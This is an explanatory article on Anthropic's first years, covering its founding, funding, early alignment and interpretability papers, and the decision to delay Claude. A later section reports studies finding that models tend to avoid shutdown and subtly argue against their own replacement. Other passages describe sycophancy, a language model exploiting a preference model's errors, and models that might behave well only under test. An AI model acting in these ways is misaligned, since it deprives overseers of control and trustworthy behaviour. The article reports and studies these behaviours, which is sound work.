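# Anthropic's first years as a yardstick for later AI labs founded in the name of safety

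## Anthropic's founding and the dates of its early record

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. In November 2026, Anthropic priced the shares for its stock-market listing at $83 each. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, put the company's value that month at $1.5 trillion.

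Anthropic's founders gave the safety of advanced AI as a main reason for the company's existence. That makes Anthropic a safety-justified lab, meaning a company that builds advanced AI and whose founders justify it largely by the need to make AI safe. Other founders have since made similar claims, and one way to judge their companies is to compare them with Anthropic at the same age. That comparison uses Anthropic's early record, meaning what it had done and published by September 2023. The record consists of safety research; a decision in 2022 not to release Claude; the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets the safeguards that more capable models require; and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

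### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*, that Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and seven more OpenAI staff joined them soon after the founding. *Anthropic PBC*, a page by the data vendor Preqin, names the founders as the two Amodeis, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Some lists add an eighth, Ben Mann.

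Accounts of why they left differ in emphasis. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, *Financial Times*, 2021) tied the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Perrigo cited one person who had spoken with Dario Amodei at the time and said Amodei distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei told Perrigo that the founders trusted each other and shared the same values, but declined to say whether he had distrusted anyone else. The public evidence on motive is therefore one unnamed person's account and the founders' own later statements. It fits a dispute about leadership and commercial pressure as well as it fits one about safety, and the founders probably did not separate these.

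Several of the people who left OpenAI had worked out the scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. By Anthropic's account, the same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

They organized the new company as a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Its directors must by law balance the stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose stated in its charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In an ordinary corporation, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, which pushes the directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's 2021 charter gave its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and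 technological improvement of humanity." Willison (2026) found that all the later versions have "long term benefit of humanity" instead.

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public first, but the public cannot make them do so. Anthropic conceded this gap in 2023 and gave it as the reason for adding the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The argument for a safety lab that builds frontier models

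Anthropic first described itself to the public in modest terms. In its May 2021 funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) promised research toward AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust," and Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the immediate term. The announcement does not mention catastrophe. Anthropic set out its full reasons for existing almost two years later, in the March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*.

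The computing power that went into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and the scaling laws implied that capability would keep rising with it. Anthropic therefore thought that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade. It worried about social disruption, including changes in the balance of power between nations, and that developers might lose the ability to tell whether a system was doing what they wanted. It illustrated the second danger with a chess novice, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots the novice's.

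Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and check whether they do. Anthropic divides its own work in roughly the same way, into developing training methods and exposing their limits. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts automatically, so no programmer has written down the rules it follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules from the numbers. Anthropic justifies this research by the worry that a capable system might behave well in every test because it recognizes the tests, in which case good behavior alone would not distinguish a safe model from a deceptive one. Amodei compared interpretability to scanning a person's brain instead of interviewing the person.

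The next step in Anthropic's argument was the most disputed. The company held that safety research needs constant experiments on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes acquire abilities suddenly. It concluded that someone had to run an institution that could work with the largest models and also put safety first. Anthropic later added that frontier models are expensive, that sales help pay for them, and that a company without a competitive product has little influence on its rivals. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, writing as the company's outside lawyers, make the strong claim that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

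Critics accept much of the essay's account of the problem but reject its solution. When the essay appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one commenter asked why Anthropic had released Claude when doing so seemed only to worsen an arms race, and added that if the purpose was to fund research, Anthropic should say so openly. Critics whom Perrigo cites also complain that Anthropic worsens competition, though they agree that its safety research is important. Others suspect that the regulation Anthropic calls for would entrench large companies, which Amodei flatly denies.

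Anthropic acknowledged the tension in the essay, writing that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It also conceded that its work on AI development might bias its view of the whole picture.

The scientific reason for a new frontier developer depends mostly on the claim that smaller models are not enough for safety research. Anthropic granted that one could imagine useful safety research on less capable systems but said it did not believe that this was the actual situation. If the claim is wrong, or if researchers can get what they need by studying other companies' models, the argument rests mostly on the commercial reason, which is harder to test because it depends on how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic.

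In the essay, Anthropic also says it sees its role as collecting the evidence and raising the alarm if making advanced AI safe turns out to be close to impossible. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he could not credibly tell governments there was a clear and present danger.

### Why outsiders treat the record as a standard

The reputation came largely from the decision to hold Claude back. Other AI executives, including Altman, had issued similar warnings about the technology, but Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community gave Amodei more credit because they took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money and acclaim. Anthropic was also the smallest and youngest of the companies then building frontier models, so it seemed to have more to lose by waiting.

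Anthropic also invited imitation. Amodei talks of a "race to the top," in which one company's safety commitments put pressure on the others to match them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish policies similar to the RSP. Anthropic was more careful about the trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company called the structure an experiment and wrote that it was not yet ready to present it "as an example to emulate."

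Nobody designed the early record as a benchmark, and its parts do not have equal standing as one. Every part was also voluntary, so a comparison with later labs measures what companies chose to do when no law required it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that the profit motive could easily override commitments of this kind, and that governments should set the thresholds.

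### Staff and funding, 2021 to 2023

Counts of Anthropic's earliest staff vary a little. Perrigo's figures add up to 14 people from OpenAI, AI Business counted at least 11, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (June 2021) put the number at about a dozen besides the Amodeis. Anthropic had around 40 people in April 2022, roughly 50 that summer, when it decided not to release Claude, and about 500 by mid-2024.

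Anthropic's funding grew much faster than its staff, at least at first. The company announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part.

Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, of $580 million. *Anthropic Report* (2024), by the data vendor Notice.co, dates the announcement to 29 April 2022. Anthropic said in the announcement that it would use the money to build large-scale infrastructure for experiments on model safety. Perrigo put FTX's share at $500 million, or about 86 percent of the total. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Most of FTX's stake in Anthropic went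 to other investors in 2024.

In May 2023 Anthropic announced a third funding round of $450 million. The venture capital firm Spark Capital led the round, and Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures also took part. The three rounds total about $1.15 billion.

The early investors Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all had ties to effective altruism, whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. They financed Anthropic before it had anything to sell. By the time the 2023 investors bought in, it had a product on the market. Notice.co estimates Anthropic's revenue at $10 million for 2022 and $150 million for 2023. The later investors also received a right to elect a director, which Anthropic created at the same time as the trust's shares.

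### The dates, and a common error about the first two years

Anthropic's age depends on which event counts as its founding. Zawya's company data page *Anthropic PBC* gives the date of incorporation as 26 January 2021, which agrees with Anthropic's own statement that it began at the start of that year. The public first heard of the company on 28 May 2021, and some reference works treat that announcement as the founding. An EA Forum entry, for instance, dates the Amodeis' founding of Anthropic to May 2021. The four-month difference affects whether some events fall within the company's first two years. The ages below are rounded to the nearest month.

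| Date | Event | Months from incorporation | Months from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2021 | Incorporation | 0 | n/a |
| 28 May 2021 | Public announcement | 4 | 0 |
| December 2021 | First research papers | 10–11 | 6–7 |
| Summer 2022 | Decision not to release Claude | about 19 | about 15 |
| 14 March 2023 | Release of Claude | 26 | 22 |
| By 24 May 2023 | Charter change creating the trust's shares | about 28 | about 24 |
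| 19 September 2023 | Announcements of the RSP and the trust | 32 | 28 |

Two of these dates are less certain than the others. Perrigo places the decision about Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, which suggests late August.

The date of the charter change is an inference. Anthropic wrote that it created Class T stock, the special shares through which the trust elects directors, at the close of its third funding round, and that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a charter passage that sets 24 May 2027 as the latest date for that majority. Counting back four years gives 24 May 2023. However, Notice.co lists the round as closing on 30 March 2023 and being announced on 24 May. If the charter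 changed in March, the ages would be 26 and 22 months.

Only the research and the delayed release of Claude belong to Anthropic's first two years, though people often place the whole early record there. The delayed release falls fully within that period only if the two years are counted from the company's public announcement rather than its incorporation. Two years from incorporation ended on 26 January 2023, when Claude was still in a closed test with partners such as Notion and Quora. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) came seven weeks later. Anthropic (2023) published the RSP on 19 September, the same day as its account of the trust. By then the company was about 28 months old counting from the announcement, or about 32 counting from incorporation, and Claude had been on sale for six months.

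A defender of the shorthand could answer, with some justification, that both the policy and the trust were under way much earlier. Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021, although the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. The trust's shares existed by late May 2023, just under two years after the announcement. Anthropic also said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it planned to publish commitments on when it would develop more capable models.

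But an outsider who examined Anthropic on its second anniversary, whether counted from its incorporation or its announcement, would have found no scaling policy and no published account of the trust. Later labs presumably have drafts too, which outsiders can't see, so a comparison of labs at the same number of months after founding has to go by what each had made public. On that basis, a two-year-old lab without a scaling policy is level with Anthropic at the same age. It falls behind only if it still has none 28 months after its announcement, or 32 months after its incorporation.

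## Research published before Claude went on sale

Anthropic published research for more than a year before it sold anything. It put out at least thirteen papers between December 2021 and 14 March 2023, when it released Claude. This count covers only papers that Anthropic itself later cited or described, each counted once at its earliest date, and excludes datasets and essays such as *Core Views on AI Safety*. The full number is probably a little higher, because the count misses any paper that Anthropic never mentioned again.

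| Month | Subject | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Guiding an assistant with a written prompt | Alignment |
| December 2021 | A mathematical account of very small language models | Interpretability |
| February 2022 | Which abilities of large models people can predict | General study of scaling |
| March 2022 | How models pick up patterns from the text in front of them | Interpretability |
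| April 2022 | Training an assistant from human choices | Alignment |
| July 2022 | Whether models know what they know | Evaluation |
| August 2022 | Provoking models into harmful answers (red-teaming) | Evaluation |
| September 2022 | How networks store more concepts than they have neurons | Interpretability |
| November 2022 | Supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge | Alignment |
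| December 2022 | Training an assistant from written principles | Alignment |
| December 2022 | Tests that language models write | Evaluation |
| January 2023 | How networks memorize their training data | Interpretability |
| February 2023 | Whether models reduce bias when told to | Evaluation |

Some of these papers could go under another heading. Much of the first, for example, covers how different training methods improve as models grow. Twelve of the thirteen appeared within two years of Anthropic's incorporation.

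### A prompted assistant

A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with three more questions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to turn such models into well-behaved assistants with very simple methods. They called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one is right about 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence, and a harmless one politely refuses to help build a bomb. The researchers admitted that these aims can conflict.

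Anthropic's researchers began with a prompt, text that the model reads before the user's message. Two of them wrote it as fourteen imaginary conversations, 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. The team tried it on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They had also written about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Prompted models picked the better answer more often, and the benefit grew with model size. The prompted models also often steered away from harmful requests, even though the assistant never refused anything in the fourteen conversations.

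Many people expected alignment to reduce performance, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. On tests of Python programming, the prompt made the small models worse but made the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. When the researchers gave the models toxic text to continue, the prompt again helped the larger ones most, by reducing the toxicity of what they wrote.

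A long prompt takes up space and computing power every time someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a second model to behave without the prompt as the first one behaved with it, a technique they named context distillation. The training minimizes

D( p(X | C) ‖ q(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p gives the original model's predictions and q gives the new model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It reaches zero when the new model, without the prompt, predicts exactly what the old one predicted with it. The substitute worked nearly as well, although human judges still chose the model with the real prompt about 53 percent of the time.

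The rest of the paper compares two ways of teaching a model good behavior. Imitation learning shows the model only good examples, while preference modeling shows it pairs of answers and trains it to give the better one a higher score. It does this by minimizing log(1 + e^(bad − good)), where "good" and "bad" are the two scores. Preference modeling did much better where quality came in degrees, as with summaries of articles. The two methods performed about equally well where an answer was either right or wrong, as with computer code that passes or fails its tests. Since most of what people want from an assistant comes in degrees, the finding gave Anthropic a good reason to collect human preferences on a large scale.

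### Training from human choices

It did so over the following months. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a method that six researchers, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had described in 2017, before Anthropic existed. The method, usually shortened to RLHF, went like this:

1. Crowdworkers, whom Anthropic hired through online marketplaces, chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness chose the better reply. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.
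2. The researchers trained a preference model to predict these choices. If it scores two replies a and b, it gives the first a 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)) chance of being the one people prefer. Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.
3. The language model then wrote replies to a large set of prompts, the preference model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. The full reward was the score minus 0.001 × D, where D again measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The penalty was so small that the researchers thought they might not need it.
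4. For about five weeks, they put improved models in front of the crowdworkers roughly every week, collected new choices and trained again.

The data included about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Early on, about twenty workers supplied roughly 80 percent of it, and in a later check the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. The "human preferences" were those of a fairly small group, and Anthropic had largely let its members decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

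The training worked well by the standards of the time. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this. Training improved the larger models on nearly all of the standard tests but made the small ones worse. Training on conversation even improved models that had specialized in programming. The gains were fairly predictable. For much of the training, the score rose in proportion to the square root of D, a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. The researchers reasoned that a small change in the model raises the score in proportion to the change, but raises D in proportion to the square of the change.

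Earlier versions of the models told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their data, in which workers had marked the more harmful of two replies, so the models learned what to avoid but never saw a thoughtful refusal. The preference model could also be badly wrong about honesty. In one test it strongly preferred a fluent, partly false account of American presidential elections to a plain admission of ignorance.

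Another experiment tested whether the scores stayed reliable as training went on. The team split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and then trained a language model against only one of the two. Both preference models gave the language model similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was gaining points from that preference model's errors. Larger preference models were less prone to this problem.

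The models are now obsolete (one told an Anthropic researcher that five is greater than seven), but preference training is still used and still has the same faults. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarizes later research on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Sharma and colleagues found it in all the leading assistants they studied and traced it partly to human judges, who favor answers that match what the user already believes. Hong and colleagues found in 2025 that alignment training strengthens the habit, while larger size and training in reasoning weaken it. Bai and colleagues had anticipated the general problem, writing that human feedback no longer penalizes a model's errors properly once they become too subtle for people to notice.

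### Constitutional AI

By December 2022 Anthropic had a way to do without human judgments of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model judge harm instead, using a short list of written principles that they called a constitution. They had picked the principles rather casually, for research purposes, and said that a broader group of people should eventually rewrite them.

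In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers. The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would help with almost anything. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant agrees and recommends an app that doesn't exist. The researchers then instruct the assistant to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. It responds that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they instruct it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new version calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble. For training, the researchers keep only the original question and the rewritten answer.

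They ran this procedure on 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these while trying to provoke earlier models, and a language model generated the rest. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a principle drawn at random from sixteen. The team then trained a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model makes the comparisons about harm. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a provocative prompt. Another model reads both, along with one of sixteen principles, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers, say 70 and 30 percent, become the training label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about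 helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and applied reinforcement learning as before. In a variant, the judging model first wrote out its reasoning. This made it overconfident, so the team limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. It almost never dodged a question, explaining its objections instead. The researchers acknowledged that part of this advantage came from how they set up the comparison. They told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to a canned one, whereas the older assistant had learned from data that probably rewarded canned refusals.

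Other results were less favorable. Models trained for too long became preachy, or assured users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for." The critiques were often inaccurate, and the largest models revised their answers about as well without them. Adding principles did not improve the harmlessness scores, though the team thought it made the answers more varied. The method also relied on people more than the idea of a self-correcting model suggests, since they still supplied every judgment about helpfulness.

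The team dropped context distillation, an earlier technique, from these experiments because reinforcement learning improved the models much more. A year after Anthropic's first paper, training no longer started from that paper's prompt.

### Two attempts to look inside

Anthropic's interpretability researchers hoped eventually to inspect a model much as a programmer reviews code.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. A model predicts the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) in a document better than the 50th because it has more text to go on. The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's prediction errors at those two positions.

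They suspected that most of it came from components called induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that moves information from earlier words to later ones. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one head marks each word with the word before it, so "sat" carries the mark "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer finds the word with that mark, "sat", and makes it more likely as the next word. This works for any repeated sequence, including random ones that were not in the model's training data.

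Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to match. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of their in-context learning ability. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

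Later experiments have strengthened parts of the answer. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three language models and tested the models on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference. This is causal evidence from complete language models, but it comes from an artificial task, so it doesn't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning in general.

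In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified model. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible parameter values. In their experiments, only three dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the length of the text.

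In the other paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained how a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, a common obstacle for researchers who examine neurons one at a time. A network can store more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions, as long as few features are present at once. They called this superposition and demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely.

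The toy network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of numbers and b is a list of offsets, both adjusted during training. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

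The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. Let W be (1, −1) and b be zero. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, then h is 0.8. Multiplying h by W gives (0.8, −0.8), ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, and the network recovers (0.8, 0). The second feature works the same way with the signs reversed. But if both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network wrongly returns (0.3, 0). Sharing therefore fails only when both features are present. If each is absent 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, that happens 4 percent of the time. A network that used its one number only for the first feature would lose the second whenever it appeared, or 20 percent of the time.

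Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

If real language models do the same, single neurons are the wrong thing to study, because the features lie in directions that involve many neurons. The researchers showed only that superposition happens in toy networks, and wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Researchers still use the toy model, sometimes for purposes that have little to do with interpretability. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), for example, uses a version with 1,000 features to study why larger networks perform better.

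### Tests of what models do

The remaining papers mostly measured behavior. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, from December 2022, Anthropic's researchers had language models write the tests, since people could not write enough questions to cover the long list of behaviors worth checking. A weakness of this method is that a test may miss a fault if the model that wrote it has the same blind spot as the model taking it.

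Three months later, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic named sycophancy and a stated desire for power as recent problems, alongside older ones such as toxicity and bias. A stated desire is weak evidence of a real one, because the model may be repeating something from its training text. Anthropic raised this difficulty itself, asking whether a model that plays a deceptive AI is only repeating stories it has read or has made the behavior part of how it acts.

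Interest in such behavior has grown since. *When AI Says It Feels* cites studies from 2023 and 2026 that found that leading models tended to avoid being shut down. One explanation is that a model can't finish its task once someone has turned it off, so the tendency need not involve any fear or self-awareness. The tests have also become subtler. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a user who is thinking of shutting down or replacing an AI system discusses the decision with the model. A good answer weighs the decision on its merits and offers help with the change, while a bad one raises reasonable-sounding worries about wasted investment or lost institutional memory to discourage it. A model that answers badly in this way never states a wish to survive, so asking it about its wishes might reveal nothing.

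Three further papers contributed to constitutional AI or addressed the same problem. In the red-teaming study, Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers try to draw harmful statements out of models and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Constitutional AI reused many of their prompts. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that their confidence closely matched their accuracy. That result made it reasonable to use a model's probabilities as training labels. Bowman and colleagues studied how a person and an AI might together supervise an AI whose answers people can't easily judge, a problem known as scalable oversight.

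### The dispute over safety research that improves products

Much of this work also made language models easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research, given its economic value, and answered that it was. If Anthropic gets credit for work that also improved its product, later labs should get credit for similar work.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic's own papers. In the RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues wrote that aligned models would probably be more "user-friendly and deployable" than untrained ones, and that this left little reason to deploy the untrained ones. The constitutional AI team wanted an assistant that didn't give canned refusals and a way to change its behavior without collecting new human labels each time, both of which any company with a chatbot would want. Anthropic later used RLHF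 and constitutional AI to train Claude.

Critics can go further and argue that better training methods may have brought the commercial race forward, since language models were awkward to use before this kind of training. Anthropic's 2022 papers deserve little of that blame, because the method was already five years old and OpenAI had used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Critics could more fairly blame the method's inventors, two of whom later helped found Anthropic.

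Anthropic gave three reasons for counting RLHF as safety research. Later techniques, including constitutional AI and the model-written tests, depended on it. More honest and cooperative models can help with alignment research itself. And if alignment makes models more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in it. With the last reason, Anthropic accepted the critics' main point, that the work has commercial value, and treated it as an advantage. But if developers spend most of the extra revenue on larger models, safety research may still fall behind.

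A separate defense is that researchers have to try alignment methods on capable models, because results from small ones are misleading. The early papers support this quite well. Prompting and RLHF both made small models worse at other tasks but left large ones unharmed or improved, so a team with only small models would have concluded that alignment makes models less capable. Bai and colleagues put the change at around 10 billion parameters and said that models close to the state of the art may have been necessary to reach the right conclusion.

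But this defense is not enough to support Anthropic's larger argument that safety requires a company at the frontier. The biggest model in the alignment papers had 52 billion parameters, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than three times as many. The interpretability papers weaken the argument further, since their best-supported results came from small models or from networks a student could train on a laptop.

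Of the thirteen papers, the objection best fits those on RLHF and constitutional AI, but it doesn't explain everything even in them. By Bai and colleagues' account, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful but not to be harmless, so Anthropic was doing something its most direct competitor had left out. That is only modest evidence of a safety motive, because business customers dislike offensive chatbots too. The experiment on exploiting the preference model is better evidence, as are the published failures. Anthropic also released its helpfulness data, which a firm interested only in its product would have kept to itself, and argued that companies should share alignment data openly and keep it separate from commercial data.

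Four of the papers could serve both safety and commercial aims. In the first, Askell and colleagues built an assistant, mainly to compare methods, and conceded that such comparisons could also help people who want more capable AI and don't care about safety. The other three, on red-teaming, calibration and bias, dealt with faults that matter to both customers and the public.

For the other seven the objection is weak. The findings about induction heads and about features arranged in a pentagon were not something anyone could sell, and the study of predictability, the model-written tests and the work on oversight were mainly about what could go wrong with AI and how to notice it. These papers may still have helped capabilities indirectly. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might explain the performance of mixture-of-experts models, a design that reduces the computation needed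 to run large models. Nearly any real understanding of neural networks carries that risk, so the risk is more a reason to be careful about what to publish than a sign of product development.

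## The decision to delay Claude

About half of those papers were out by the time Anthropic had a chatbot it might have sold. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first Claude to spring 2022. Perrigo's account begins that summer, when the company had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen. The two dates may refer to different stages of training.

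According to Perrigo, Amodei made the decision. A release could have brought Anthropic fame and money, but he feared it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he chose to do more internal safety testing instead. Neither source mentions a board vote or a disagreement among the staff, so outsiders know very little about how he reached the decision.

The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*, which reposts a TechCrunch report, dates Anthropic's closed test of Claude to late 2022. Claude went on sale the following March, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Its launch was much quieter than ChatGPT's. Organizations had to request access to Claude, while anyone could sign up for ChatGPT.

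If Amodei decided in late August, the delay lasted about six and a half months. Only the first three months could have held back a race, because ChatGPT then started one. The remaining months delayed only Anthropic, and may have had as much to do with logistics as with caution. A spokesperson told TechCrunch at the launch that the company had spent several months investing in the infrastructure to serve its models.

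### Reasons given before and after Anthropic's success

Anthropic published its first known explanation of the delay on 8 March 2023, six days before Claude went on sale. The company said it had decided to prioritize using Claude "for safety research rather than public deployments," and had begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The explanation follows a statement that Anthropic generally doesn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress.

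That was more than six months after the decision, but the reasoning predated it. In March 2022, in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei argued against building models far bigger than other organizations' and against stirring up excitement about them. He wanted to do safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. He said this publicly before Anthropic had Claude to withhold, which is the best evidence that the company did not invent the motive afterward.

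When Anthropic's essay appeared on LessWrong in March 2023, one commenter gave the company credit for the delay, writing that it could have released Claude before ChatGPT and probably gained a lot of investment and hype. Another was less sure that the restraint had worked. He believed that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude's abilities, and guessed there was about a 30 percent chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic helped to start the race by building Claude at all. A reply pointed out that the decision to release ChatGPT was still OpenAI's.

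Anthropic was much more successful by the time of the later accounts, which put more emphasis on the race and on what Anthropic lost by waiting. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut." In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to be the one to start a race.

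Amodei made his strongest claims about the delay in February 2026, in People by WTF's *The AI Tsunami Is Here*, a podcast interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath. When Kamath said that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, Amodei asked listeners to judge Anthropic by its actions and gave the delay as his first example. He said it was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that," but that the world had probably gained a few months in return. NDTV reported this as a revelation, although Anthropic had published the basic facts almost three years earlier.

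The claim about time fits the dates, if "a few months" means about three. The claim about money is plausible, but nobody can measure it. Perrigo thought the decision had likely cost billions of dollars. Both estimates assume that about 50 people, who did not yet have the capacity to serve a large public, could have had something like ChatGPT's success. An earlier Claude might instead have sold modestly to businesses, which is roughly what the later one did at first. In the same interview, Amodei described Anthropic as "an enterprise company," so the lead it gave up was in a market it no longer treats as its main one.

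### The alleged promise and the release of Claude 3

The delay led some people to believe that Anthropic had a standing rule to train frontier models but let other labs release such models first. The disagreement over whether it had promised this became public in March 2024, when it released Claude 3. Anthropic said the new models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. It added that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI toward good outcomes.

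Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic's first funding round, had a different understanding. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 EA Forum post, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The post describes this as the general feeling around Anthropic in 2022, but "not a hard public commitment."

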